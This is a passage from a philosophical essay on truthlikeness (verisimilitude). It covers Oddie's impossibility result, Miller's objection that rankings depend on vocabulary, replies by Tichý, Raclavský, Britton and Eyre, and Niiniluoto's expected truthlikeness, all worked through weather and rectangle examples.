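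Schurz and Weingartner raise a different objection in *Zwart and Franssen’s impossibility theorem holds for possible-world-accounts …* (2010). They argue that the conflict comes from representing a theory as a list of alternative worlds joined by "or". If we instead represent it as a set of small claims joined by "and", content and likeness agree. "Cold and dry" then consists of two false claims and "cold" of only one, so the longer forecast has more false content and is also less like the truth. They prove that their numerical likeness measure agrees with their content comparison whenever that comparison ranks two theories.

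This avoids the theorem, but mainly because both considerations now depend on the same list of true and false parts. The conflict arose from counting strength in a false theory's favour, and content in this sense no longer does so. Miller and Kuipers, who do count it, could reply that Schurz and Weingartner have removed one of the two conflicting considerations.

### Oddie's own impossibility result

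Oddie's looser test for likeness accounts admits almost any measure, including one that just adds up distances. In 2013 he therefore asked what follows if a likeness account must also satisfy his three extension principles (uniform distance, Pareto and difference), which lead to averaging. He proved that if an averaging measure respects the value of content for truths, no false statement is closer to the truth than a tautology. Popper's definition has the same defect, known as the absolute worthlessness of falsehoods.

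With finitely many worlds, there is a short way to see why.

1. Suppose some false statement has a lower average distance than the tautology, which allows every world.
2. The false statement must then allow at least one world, *w*, that is closer than the tautology's average. Since the statement is false, *w* is not the actual world.
3. Consider the statement that rules out *w* and nothing else. It is true, and it is stronger than the tautology.
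4. Removing a world that is closer than average raises the average. The stronger truth is therefore further from the whole truth than the tautology, which violates the value of content for truths.

In the weather example, "hot, rainy and still" is at distance 1 and the tautology is at 1.5. The negation of "hot, rainy and still" is the true statement "cold, dry or windy", whose average distance is 11/7, or about 1.57.

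An averaging measure can still satisfy the value of content for truths if we change the distances between worlds. The simplest change is to use a flat distance, which puts every world other than the actual one at distance 1. "Cold, rainy and windy" is then no more like the actual weather than "cold, dry and still". A true statement that allows *k* worlds has one at distance 0 and *k* − 1 at distance 1, so its average is 1 − 1/*k*. Every false statement has an average of 1.

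| Statement | Average with flat distances |
|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy (the whole truth) | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | 1/2 |
| Hot | 3/4 |
| Hot or not hot | 7/8 |
| Any false statement | 1 |

If worlds have unequal probabilities, the distance of a true statement from the whole truth is 1 minus the ratio of the whole truth's probability to the statement's. (The encyclopedia prints this ratio upside down, which would make the distances negative.) Stronger truths are closer, as Popper wanted, but all falsehoods are equally far away, and farther than any truth. This measure preserves every ranking that Popper's original definition gives, so his definition is in a sense a likeness account for someone who thinks that no world is more like the actual one than any other.

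Few people will accept that "there are nine planets" is further from the truth than "there are 0 or more". According to the encyclopedia, uniform distance and Pareto are compelling, so we have to give up either the difference principle or the value of content for truths. Giving up the difference principle is enough, at least in the weather example. A patchwork measure could give each false statement the average of its worlds' distances, and each true statement a tenth of their sum. The last row of the next table shows how this measure performs.

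| Measure | A falsehood can be closer than a tautology | A stronger truth is always closer | Strengthening a falsehood can make it worse | Uniform distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average with flat distances | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size of symmetric difference | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Min-sum, equal weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
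| Schurz and Weingartner's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Patchwork | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody would seriously propose the patchwork measure. It gives "hot, rainy and windy, or else cold, dry and still" a value of 0.3, but changing "windy" to "still" in the first half changes the value to 2. A likeness theorist will say that such a small change in one of the worlds shouldn't matter so much. A content theorist can reply that the change isn't small, because it turns a truth into a falsehood.

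### What would settle the matter

Which condition to give up depends partly on whether one trusts judgements about particular cases, as Tichý did, or general principles, as Popper and Miller did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Popper and Miller sometimes seem to be constructing a new concept instead of explaining an existing one. Niiniluoto favours a third method, reflective equilibrium, which gives neither cases nor principles automatic priority and revises either until they fit together.

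Niiniluoto's method is the most sensible of the three, but it does not guarantee a single answer. He keeps the principle of the value of content for truths and gives up uniform distance and difference, while Oddie does the reverse. Both positions are consistent, and both fit the easy cases, such as the forecasts with one, two and three mistakes.

Agreeing on what the measure is for would help. Suppose a traveller knows only that the weather is "hot or dry", and has to pack immediately. If she picks one of the six allowed kinds of weather at random, she will be wrong about 1.5 features on average. If she knows only that it is "hot, dry or windy", she will be wrong about 1.43. For her purpose, average error is the right measure, and the weaker truth is slightly better. But if she has time to investigate, and can rule out wrong possibilities one at a time, the stronger truth is better, because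 "hot or dry" leaves five to rule out and the weaker statement leaves six.

After his definition failed, Popper suggested that the problem might have no solution "by purely logical means" and that truthlikeness might have to be relative to problems. Zwart and Franssen agree. In their example, a classroom has 21 students, all female. "There are 20 students" seems closer to the truth than "there are 19". If the first answer adds that the students are all male and the second that they are all female, the second may be closer. Someone who only needs to know how many chairs to put out will still prefer the first. If the right measure depends on the purpose, no single measure is correct for every question, just as no single choice of min-sum weights is.

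### Doing without a formal measure

After giving up on a formal definition, Popper was content to leave truthlikeness undefined and relied on examples such as Newton's improvement on Copernicus and Galileo. Johansson defends this position in more detail. If a bus leaves at 18.30, a timetable that says 18.40 is closer to the truth than one that says 19.00, and nobody needs a theory of truthlikeness to see it. He thinks whole theories can be compared informally too, and that special relativity, for instance, is more truthlike than Newtonian mechanics.

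Johansson compares such judgements with the opinions frequent travellers form about which countries are richer, more equal or less corrupt. Social scientists later built indexes of these things, such as gross national product per head, but the indexes did not replace the informal notions. When the United Nations Development Programme adopted its Human Development Index, which also covers life expectancy and education, people could argue about whether it was an improvement only because they already had some idea of what it was supposed to measure. Johansson infers that informal rankings make some sense even where nobody has managed to build an index.

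He also treats truthlikeness as a regulative idea, Kant's term for a notion that guides inquiry without describing anything we know. Scientists can use it to decide what to look for. They can even aim at truthlikeness, as when physicists treat planets as points or ignore friction.

This is a good defence of the concept against the charge that it is meaningless without a definition, but it is less clear whether it avoids the impossibility results. Dropping numbers is not enough, because Zwart and Franssen's theorem is about rankings. But an informal judge can also refuse to rank some pairs, which helps because the contradiction in their proof arises from calling X and Y a tie and X and Z a tie. Someone who says only that she can't compare X with Y, or X with Z, can consistently put Y above Z.

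She then cannot rank theories in the hard cases, where one is more informative and the other makes fewer mistakes. Economic and climate models, for which Johansson thinks truthlikeness should be the aim, often present this choice. One model might predict rainfall for every district and get many districts wrong, while another gives only a national figure and gets it nearly right. If she does rank them, she is weighing information against error, as Niiniluoto's formula does, but without stating the weights. A traveller also uses unstated weights when he calls one country better off than another because it is richer, although people in the second live longer. The Human Development Index also has to weigh income against life expectancy, but its formula is public, so critics can see what they are disagreeing with.

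## Whether the ranking survives a change of vocabulary

We have to choose which features to count before we can weight them. The likeness measures count mistakes about heat, rain and wind, but nothing in them justifies that choice. In 1974, the year he helped to refute Popper's definition, David Miller argued that a different choice of features can reverse the ranking of two forecasts, even when both sets can express exactly the same forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most powerful and influential argument against the whole likeness approach.

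### Minnesotan and arizonan weather

Miller invented two words for describing weather. Weather is *minnesotan* (*m*) if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *arizonan* (*a*) if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy. If it is cold and minnesotan, for example, it must be dry. So the new vocabulary distinguishes the same eight kinds of weather as the old one. The actual weather, which is hot, rainy and windy, is also hot, minnesotan and arizonan.

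| World | Old vocabulary | Mistakes | New vocabulary | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | h∧r∧w | 0 | h∧m∧a | 0 |
| 2 | h∧r∧¬w | 1 | h∧m∧¬a | 1 |
| 3 | h∧¬r∧w | 1 | h∧¬m∧a | 1 |
| 4 | h∧¬r∧¬w | 2 | h∧¬m∧¬a | 2 |
| 5 | ¬h∧r∧w | 1 | ¬h∧¬m∧¬a | 3 |
| 6 | ¬h∧r∧¬w | 2 | ¬h∧¬m∧a | 2 |
| 7 | ¬h∧¬r∧w | 2 | ¬h∧m∧¬a | 2 |
| 8 | ¬h∧¬r∧¬w | 3 | ¬h∧m∧a | 1 |

The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake in the original vocabulary. In the new vocabulary it contains three, because cold, rainy weather is not minnesotan and cold, windy weather is not arizonan. The forecast "cold, dry and still" is wrong on all three counts in the original vocabulary. In the new vocabulary it is wrong only about the temperature, because cold, dry weather is minnesotan and cold, still weather is arizonan.

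Miller defined the new words in terms of the old ones, but we can also define the old words in terms of the new ones, using definitions of the same form. Weather is rainy if and only if it is *hot if and only if minnesotan*, and windy if and only if it is *hot if and only if arizonan*. To someone who grew up with the new vocabulary, "rainy" would look like the contrived word. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either set.

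The change also affects incomplete statements. On the average measure, the true statement "rainy" is at distance 1.0 from the truth in the old vocabulary. In the new one, the four worlds it allows are at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its average is 1.5, the same as a tautology's. Accounts that count relevant consequences have the same problem. Schurz and Weingartner's weights give "cold, rainy and windy" a score of 1 and "cold, dry and still" a score of −3, and the new vocabulary swaps these scores.

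These two words are one choice among many. Any vocabulary with three yes-or-no features gives three false forecasts with one mistake, three with two mistakes and one with three. There are 140 ways to assign the seven false forecasts to these numbers of mistakes, and for each way we can define three features that produce it. For any two false forecasts, the first is closer to the truth in 50 of the 140 arrangements, the second is closer in another 50, and they tie in the remaining 40.

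Counting every definable feature would not help either. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* connects Miller's argument with the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe published in 1969. According to the theorem, a swan is as similar to a duck as another duck is. In the weather example, any two different kinds of weather agree on exactly 128 of the 256 possible statements, so if all statements count equally, every kind of weather is equally like every other. A likeness theorist therefore has to select some features and ignore the rest.

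### The same reversal with numbers

Miller published a numerical version in 1975, and Popper gave a simpler example of it in 1979, which Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, reproduces. Suppose two theories each predict the values of two quantities, *x* and *y*. Now define two more:

p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x

| | x | y | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
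| First prediction | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Second prediction | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |

The first prediction is closer to the truth on both *x* and *y*, with errors of 0.1 and 0, compared with 0.15 and 0.225 for the second. On *p* and *q*, however, the second is closer, with errors of 0.075 and 0, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 for the first. The second prediction is too high on both *x* and *y*, so its errors largely cancel when we subtract a multiple of one from a multiple of the other. The first prediction's error in *x* doesn't cancel because it has no error in *y*.

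Again the definitions are symmetrical, since x = q − 2p and y = 2q − 3p. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, notes that the same kind of redefinition reverses many other comparisons. Some linear redefinition will reverse the ranking of two predictions whenever neither one's errors are a multiple of the other's. When one set of errors is a multiple of the other, as when one theory is off by 0.1 on both quantities and another by 0.2 on both, every linear redefinition keeps the first theory ahead.

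Miller also gave an example with more familiar quantities, a rectangle 34 units long and 23 wide. Suppose one person guesses 35 by 24 and another guesses 36 by 21. The first is off by 1 on each side and the second by 2. The true area is 782 and the true perimeter is 114. The first guess implies an area of 840 and a perimeter of 118, and the second implies 756 and 114. So the second guess is less accurate about the length and width but more accurate about the area and perimeter.

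Eyre reports that Miller took such reversals to show that one false theory can never be nearer the truth than another. Popper was tempted to say that physics was tottering, as Frege had said of arithmetic on learning of Russell's paradox. Popper thought there were good reasons to believe that physics was not, but he knew of no general way to avoid the problem.

In a 1986 book, Oddie responded that the argument must contain a mistake, because similar reasoning would discredit the notions of accuracy, change, structure and confirmation. In the case of change, if hot, rainy and windy weather turns cold while the rain and wind continue, one feature has changed in the old vocabulary and three in the new.

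Fitelson extends the argument to the scores for confidence that James Joyce defends. Suppose someone has confidence 1/2 in a statement and 1/4 in its negation. These don't add up to 1, and confidences of 5/8 and 3/8 get a better Brier score whether the statement is true or false. Fitelson defines two new quantities from which we can recover the original pair. When the comparison uses these quantities instead, the confidences of 1/2 and 1/4 do better in both cases. He takes this to show that Joyce needs to explain more precisely what a confidence is an estimate of.

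That is a more useful lesson than Oddie's. The number of features that changed when the weather turned cold depends on which features we count, but that doesn't mean nothing changed. Similarly, Miller's examples count against the claim that one theory is closer to the truth than another no matter how we describe them, but they don't show that it is meaningless to say the first guess was closer to the rectangle's length and width.

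### Natural features

Most people's first reaction is that heat, rain and wind are real features of the weather and that being minnesotan is not. The philosopher David Armstrong held that only some predicates correspond to genuine universals, and that discovering which ones do is a job for developed science. David Lewis similarly distinguished "sparse" properties, which are few and natural, from the unlimited number of others we could define. In a passage quoted in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, he says that sharing sparse properties "makes for qualitative similarity" and that sharing the others has nothing to do with it.

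If we accept this distinction, the ugly duckling theorem no longer poses a problem, because most of the features that a duck shares with a swan don't count. But the distinction is hard to apply to the weather. Armstrong's best guide to genuine universals is the list of basic terms in fundamental physics, which is unlikely to include "hot", "rainy" or "windy". Perhaps we could count features that are fairly natural, even if they are not fundamental, but we would then need to know how natural each one is.

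The encyclopedia considers the objection that we can't estimate truthlikeness without knowing which features count. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. With the old vocabulary, we can be sure that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy". The two forecasts differ only about the rain, so the first contains one fewer mistake whatever the temperature and wind. With the new vocabulary, we can't be sure, because if the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the first forecast contains three mistakes and the second contains two.

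In reply, the encyclopedia suggests that we could have evidence about which features are natural, perhaps from their part in causal relations, and could weight the possible distances accordingly. Suppose we know that the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and we give probability *c* to the old features being the natural ones and 1 − *c* to the new ones. The expected distance of the forecast "cold, rainy and windy" is then c + 3(1 − c), or 3 − 2c. The distance of "cold, dry and windy" is 2 under both sets of features, so the first forecast has the smaller expected distance if *c* is more than 1/2. Most people would put *c* well above 1/2, since rain wets the streets and nothing comparable seems to depend on whether the weather is minnesotan.

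This answers the minnesotan example well, provided that the features involved in causes are also the ones that make things similar. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* is sympathetic to the possibility that no single class of properties can fill all the roles philosophers have given to sparse properties, which include being involved in causes and making things similar.

Naturalness is less help with the rectangle, because length and width are natural quantities and so are area and perimeter. Classical mechanics can likewise take either mass and position or mass and momentum as its basic quantities, and both choices are reasonable. Naturalness can rule out the strangest vocabularies, but several reasonable ones may remain, and the ranking can still differ between them.

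### Whether the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities

Tichý rejected Miller's assumption that we can translate one vocabulary into the other. For Tichý, a possible world assigns yes or no to each of a particular set of basic features, so different features give different worlds. The encyclopedia supports this with an argument about the cube of possible worlds, where two worlds are adjacent if they differ in only one feature.

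1. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" describe adjacent worlds.
2. Their supposed translations, "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" and "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", describe worlds at opposite corners of the other cube.
3. If both translations were correct, the same two worlds would be both adjacent and not adjacent.
4. So at least one of the translations is wrong.

The argument assumes that a world's neighbours are part of what makes it the world it is. Fine endorses this kind of reply in his truthmaker account. But Miller can answer that worlds are neighbours only relative to how we describe them.

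A second argument, which also goes back to Tichý, does not need that assumption. Raclavský's *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated. A Farewell to Miller's Argument* presents it as a charge of equivocation. If we define "minnesotan" in terms of heat and rain, it is only an abbreviation, and we should expand it before counting mistakes. "Cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan" then becomes "cold, rainy and windy", which contains one mistake, so the ranking does not reverse. If we treat being minnesotan as a basic feature, independent of rain, we lose the definition that allowed us to translate. Miller needs both readings, the first to translate the forecasts and the second to count three mistakes.

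The dilemma shows that Miller has not proved that the likeness approach contradicts itself, but the choice between vocabularies may still be a problem. If two people stand in the same street in cold, rainy and windy weather, and each describes it in their own vocabulary, it is hard to believe that they are describing different possibilities.

Raclavský partly accepts this. In his version, sentences from the two vocabularies may be true in the same worlds, but they differ in meaning because they are built from different concepts. Truthlikeness then depends on the theory, the conceptual system, and the truth as stated in that system. A theory can therefore be closer to the truth relative to one system and further from it relative to another without contradiction.

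In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský thinks that expecting truthlikeness to stay the same when the conceptual system changes is as absurd as expecting a distance to be the same number in metres and in yards. The comparison fails because Miller's change of vocabulary reverses the ranking, and no change of units reverses the order of distances. Switching from metres to yards multiplies every distance by about 1.09, so if one tree is nearer than another in metres, it is nearer in yards too.

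Miller was not persuaded by any of this, and complained in *Not Much Has Changed. A Rejoinder to Raclavský* (2008) that the debate had hardly advanced. Raclavský quotes him as rejecting the idea that each proposition is "tied by an umbilical cord" to a single set of basic features. Miller also objected that scientists often restate their theories in new basic terms, and that an account like Tichý's does not explain what to do when this happens.

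Raclavský says that whether a new term changes the ranking depends on the term. If a meteorologist introduces "floridian" to mean "rainy if and only if windy", we can replace the word with its definition, and no ranking changes. If the climate changed so much that describing it required a new basic feature, the rankings ought to change, because there would be more to get right. These answers are sensible, but they don't cover the case that worries Miller, in which scientists express the same content in a different set of basic terms.

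Miller and Taliga (2008), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, give an example of such an exchange. A mathematician can develop the theory of orderings with either "less than" or "less than or equal to" as the basic term. Each is definable from the other, and nothing important depends on the choice. This is true of what the axioms imply, since every theorem in one version has a counterpart in the other. But a likeness theorist already thinks that closeness to the truth depends on more than what a theory implies, so the example doesn't settle whether basic terms matter to closeness.

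Miloš Taliga, Miller's ally in this exchange, accepts in *Why Verisimilitude Should Not Be Dependent on Conceptual Systems* (2008) that the dependence may be natural, but calls it "hardly acceptable". A similar worry appears in the encyclopedia. Two groups of researchers, each using one of the two vocabularies, could reach corresponding conclusions from the same evidence, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. A realist who finds this intolerable has to say that some vocabularies are better than others, and then either return to natural features or find another way to choose.

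### Similarity spaces, knowledge and shared parts

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions of a space of qualities. A region is convex if it contains everything that lies between any two of its points. On the original weather cube, the hot worlds, the rainy worlds and the windy worlds each form a convex region, but the minnesotan worlds don't. Worlds 1 and 7 are both minnesotan, but every shortest path between them passes through world 3 or world 5, neither of which is minnesotan.

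This explains why "minnesotan" seems so odd, but it relies on the original cube. If we draw the other cube, with one direction for each of the new features, the minnesotan worlds form a convex region and the rainy ones don't. To choose between the cubes, we need evidence that one of them is right. Gärdenfors has a good deal of evidence from psychology and linguistics, and it may well show that people sort weather by rain and wind, but a realist wants to know whether the world is sorted that way too.

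Convexity cannot distinguish *x* and *y* from *p* and *q* if "between" means lying on the straight line joining two points. Linear redefinitions keep straight lines straight, so a region that is convex in *x* and *y* is also convex in *p* and *q*.

In 1991 the philosopher Eric Barnes tried to avoid the problem by comparing what people know. He agreed with Miller that the number of basic truths in a false theory depends on the vocabulary, but argued that, on certain assumptions, the number of known truths does not. Suppose someone wrongly believes that it is cold and dry, and infers that it is minnesotan. The conclusion is true only by luck, because it rests on two mistakes, and few philosophers would call it knowledge. But someone who sees rain through the window knows that it is raining, whatever other words they use for the weather.

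Barnes may be right that science aims at knowledge and that progress in knowledge does not depend on vocabulary. But progress in knowledge differs from progress in truthlikeness, because only knowledge depends on how people came to hold their beliefs. Someone who guesses that there are 9 planets knows no more about the number than someone who guesses 9 billion, but the first guess is much closer to the truth.

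Britton (2004), in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, argues that Barnes can't avoid metaphysics in this way. Her own solution is to distinguish basic properties from composite ones and to treat composite properties that share a component as partly identical. For example, if heat is a component of being minnesotan and of being arizonan, the three mistakes in "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan" look like a single mistake about heat, counted three times.

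This attractive diagnosis also works in the opposite direction. If being minnesotan is basic, then being rainy is a composite of heat and being minnesotan, and we could say that "cold, dry and still" contains one mistake about heat, counted three times. Britton accepts that the solution requires a real metaphysical distinction between basic and composite properties. We can therefore use her proposal only once we know which properties are basic, and we still need a way to find that out.

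### Letting measurement errors decide

Eyre, who has worked at the UK's Met Office, thinks the mistake was to compare predictions with the truth by simple subtraction. Scientists compare predictions with measurements, which always have some uncertainty. An error of 0.2 matters if the instrument is accurate to 0.01, but not if it is accurate only to 1. The statistician I. J. Good had sketched a similar reply in 1975, but Miller pointed out that Good's diagram did not show what it was supposed to.

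Suppose first that the predictions are exact and that measurements of *x* and *y* have independent errors of the same typical size. Eyre's measure of misfit, which he calls a cost, is then the sum of the squared differences, divided by the square of that typical size. If we take the size as 1, the costs are

first prediction: 0.1² + 0² = 0.010

second prediction: 0.15² + 0.225² ≈ 0.073

To find the cost in terms of *p* and *q*, we have to convert the measurement errors as well as the predictions. Both *p* and *q* depend on *x* and *y*, so an error in *x* affects both, and their errors are strongly correlated. If Δp and Δq are the differences between the predicted and measured values, the cost becomes

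13Δp² − 16ΔpΔq + 5Δq²

For the first prediction, Δp is −0.2 and Δq is −0.3, which gives 0.52 − 0.96 + 0.45 = 0.010. For the second, Δp is −0.075 and Δq is 0, which again gives about 0.073. The first prediction is closer to the truth by the same margin in both vocabularies.

Eyre proves that this holds for every reversible linear redefinition, as long as the errors are normally distributed. He argues that it extends, at least approximately, to other distributions and to smooth nonlinear redefinitions. The mathematics is correct. Converting the errors along with the predictions guarantees the same result.

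But the proof depends on a particular assumption about the errors. If measurements of *p* and *q* have equal and independent errors, the calculation gives the opposite result.

| Which errors are equal and independent | Cost of first prediction | Cost of second prediction | Closer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in x and y | 0.010 | 0.073 | First |
| Errors in p and q | 0.130 | 0.006 | Second |

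The costs in each row stay the same whether we calculate them with *x* and *y* or with *p* and *q*. Which prediction is closer still depends on which of the two rows we use.

Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, applies the method to the weather and finds the same thing. He replaces "hot" and "cold" with a scale on which a typical hot day is 1 and a typical cold day is −1, and does the same for rain and wind. If the errors in heat, rain and wind are equal and independent, each mistake adds 4 to the cost, so "cold, rainy and windy" has a cost of 4 and "cold, dry and still" a cost of 12, in either vocabulary. If the errors in the new quantities are equal and independent instead, the costs are 12 and 4.

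This is still progress, because we can investigate instruments and their errors. A thermometer, a rain gauge and an anemometer are separate devices, and a fault in one has little effect on the others. Nobody makes a device that detects minnesotan weather without measuring heat and rain. Eyre's assumptions also don't have to hold exactly. If the errors in *x* and *y* are equal in size but correlated, the first prediction remains closer unless the correlation is above about 0.94.

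In other cases the answer depends on the equipment. Someone who measures the two sides of a rectangular field with a tape will have roughly independent errors in length and width. Someone who walks round the edge with a measuring wheel and estimates the area from an aerial photograph will have roughly independent errors in perimeter and area. These two people could rank the same two guesses about the same field differently, so a new instrument could reverse a ranking.

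Eyre accepts that closeness changes with time in this way, and calls timeless verisimilitude "a flawed concept in principle". That is a large concession for a realist. An ancient astronomer who thought there were five planets was three short of the truth, and we can explain why without mentioning how well anyone could count planets. Eyre has a good account of how well a prediction fits the observations, which he agrees is a different matter from Popper's problem. His account helps with truthlikeness mainly by giving one respectable reason for treating some quantities as basic.

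### Rankings relative to a set of features

The symmetric-difference measure gives the same ranking in every vocabulary, but it ties "cold, rainy and windy" with "cold, dry and still". Any other measure that is completely independent of vocabulary must also tie them.

"Cold, dry and still" has the same form in the new vocabulary, ¬h∧m∧a, as "cold, rainy and windy" has in the old one, ¬h∧r∧w. In both vocabularies, the truth consists of three claims without negation. A measure that works from these descriptions must therefore give the first forecast the same score in the new vocabulary as it gives the second in the old. If changing the vocabulary also leaves every score unchanged, the two forecasts must tie. The same argument applies to any two false statements that are true in the same number of possible worlds, so the measure can depend only on truth value and strength. It would then give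 "there are nine planets" and "there are nine billion planets" the same score.

Anyone who thinks that nine is closer must therefore accept some dependence on features. Raclavský reports that Niiniluoto made truthlikeness relative to conceptual systems as early as 1978, and I think this is right. Once we fix the features, it is an objective matter which of two theories is closer to the truth. Whoever makes the comparison has to name the features and defend them, perhaps because they play a causal role, because we can measure them independently, or because they matter for some purpose. The field's perimeter matters for buying a fence, for example, and its width for buying a gate to fit across one end.

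Often we don't need to choose between the defensible sets of quantities. If a third person guesses that Miller's rectangle is 38 by 27, they are off by 4 on each side, by 244 on the area and by 16 on the perimeter, which is worse than 35 by 24 on all four. A realist who says that Newton was nearer the truth than Kepler can check this in the same way, by comparing the two theories on positions, momenta and any other quantities that physicists have good reason to use.

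## Estimating distance from a truth nobody knows

Every ranking so far has relied on a known truth. The rectangle is 34 by 23, there are eight planets, and the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Physicists comparing two current theories have no known truth to check them against.

Some philosophers have concluded that truthlikeness is useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Larry Laudan, L. J. Cohen and W. H. Newton-Smith, who wrote between 1977 and 1981, and presents a common form of the argument as a dilemma. Either we can find out the truth, in which case we don't need to know how close our theories are to it, or we can't, in which case we can't find out how close they are either.

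An examiner who has all the answers still needs some idea of closeness to grade wrong answers, so the claim that closeness is useless once we know the truth is too strong. The claim that we cannot know closeness when we don't know the truth is more serious.

### Learning truths can take us further away

People can learn part of the truth without learning all of it. For example, someone who hears from a reliable source that tomorrow will be hot has added a truth to her beliefs. Whether she is entitled to think that this brings her closer to the whole truth about tomorrow's weather depends on what else she believes.

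Suppose someone believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7. She now believes that there are 100, and her average distance from the truth has risen from 46.5 to 92. She is also worse off by the min-sum measure, as were the astronomers who had to give up the answer 10 and keep 20.

If all her beliefs had been true to start with, the min-sum measure would guarantee that another truth brought her closer. This guarantee is of little use to a fallibilist, who can rarely be sure that it applies. The average measure does not offer even that much. The encyclopedia says that, on the average measure, adding a basic truth to a true theory always brings it closer, but this is not quite right. Add a fourth feature, cloudy or clear, and suppose that the weather is hot, rainy, windy and cloudy. A forecaster correctly believes that it is one of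 the following:

- hot, rainy, windy and cloudy (distance 0)
- hot, dry, still and clear (distance 3)
- cold, rainy, windy and cloudy (distance 1)

The average distance is 1.33. If she learns that it is hot, she drops the last possibility and the average rises to 1.5.

Degrees of belief can go wrong in the same way, as Dunn (2018) points out in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*. In a simplified version of his example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy, but a forecaster gives this a probability of only 0.01. She gives 0.8 to "cold, rainy and windy" and 0.19 to "hot, dry and still". When she learns that it is hot, she rules out the cold option and scales up the other two, so "hot, dry and still" rises to 0.95. This true information misleads her about the rain and the wind, lowering her confidence in each from 0.81 to 0.05.

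### Expected truthlikeness

In 1977 Niiniluoto proposed that we estimate truthlikeness instead of trying to know it for certain. We already do this with other quantities we can't observe. We can't determine a bent coin's exact chance of landing heads, however many times we toss it. But if we start by treating every value as equally likely and see 70 heads in 100 tosses, our best estimate is about 0.70.

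Expected truthlikeness is the average truthlikeness of a theory over the possible truths, weighted by their probability on the evidence:

ETL(A | e) = Σ TL(A | Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ | e)

Here C₁, C₂ and so on are the possible complete answers to the question, and *e* is the evidence. P(Cᵢ | e) is the probability of Cᵢ given the evidence, and TL(A | Cᵢ) is how truthlike theory A would be if Cᵢ were true. If we use distances instead of truthlikeness, we get an expected distance, and lower is better.

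Suppose we no longer know what the weather is, but the evidence gives probability 0.5 to "hot, rainy and windy", 0.3 to "hot, rainy and still" and 0.2 to "cold, dry and still". We can then compare two forecasts:

| If the truth is | Probability | Distance of h∧r∧¬w | Distance of ¬h∧r∧w |
|---|---|---|---|
| h∧r∧w | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| h∧r∧¬w | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| ¬h∧¬r∧¬w | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected distance | | 0.9 | 1.5 |

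The expected distance of "hot, rainy and still" is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 2) = 0.9, and that of "cold, rainy and windy" is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.5. We therefore have reason to think that "hot, rainy and still" is closer to the truth, although it probably isn't true. We don't need the exact probabilities here, because it is at least as close as the other forecast in all three possibilities.

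Expected distance can differ a good deal from probability:

| Statement | Probability | Expected distance (average measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Hot and rainy | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hot or not hot | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The top three tie because the chance of wind is exactly even, so on the average measure a guess about it makes no difference.

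A statement we know to be false can even have the lowest expected distance from the truth. Suppose we know that the weather differs from "hot, rainy and windy" in exactly one respect, and each of the three possibilities is equally likely. "Hot, rainy and windy" is then false, but its distance from the truth is exactly 1. Each of the three forecasts that might be true has a one-in-three chance of being at distance 0 and a two-in-three chance of being at distance 2, so its expected distance is 1.33.

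*Degrees of riskiness, falsifiability, and truthlikeness* (Vignero and Wenmackers, 2021) adapts a 1990 example about stock-market pundits. One pundit predicts that an index will end the year within a narrow range, and another gives a range ten times as wide with the same centre. The index ends just outside the narrow range. This refutes the precise prediction, so all the probability goes to the vague one. But most people would be more curious about how the precise pundit came so close, and the probabilities alone don't justify that curiosity.

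This also helps with the other half of the dilemma. Someone who assigns a probability to every possible truth still needs a notion of closeness to decide which false theory to work with.

### What the estimate takes for granted

To calculate expected truthlikeness, we need a list of possible truths, a probability for each, and an agreed distance.

The estimate may be badly wrong if the list doesn't include the truth. In 1850 no physicist's list included general relativity, so nobody could have allowed for it when estimating how close Newton's theory was to the truth.

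Probabilities for general theories are hard to assign. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* explains, Carnap's method gives any universal law a starting probability of zero in an infinite universe, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Hintikka's method avoids this by starting with equal probabilities for his constituents, each of which lists the kinds of thing that exist. Suppose we want to know which of the eight kinds of weather ever occur in some place. If no new kind appears for years, the probability that we have seen them all approaches 1. The expected truthlikeness of any theory about which kinds occur there then approaches the truthlikeness it would have if we had seen them all. If cold, dry and still weather occurs there once in a thousand years, the estimate may stay near the wrong value for centuries. Philosophers have worked out this method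 in detail only for simple languages without relations.

People can agree on a distance from the truth only if they agree on which features to compare, and that choice is controversial. Even numerical answers can be hard to rank. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, imagines a house full of able-bodied people with 90 legs between them. He thinks 94 is a much better answer than 91, because each person has two legs, so the total can't be odd.

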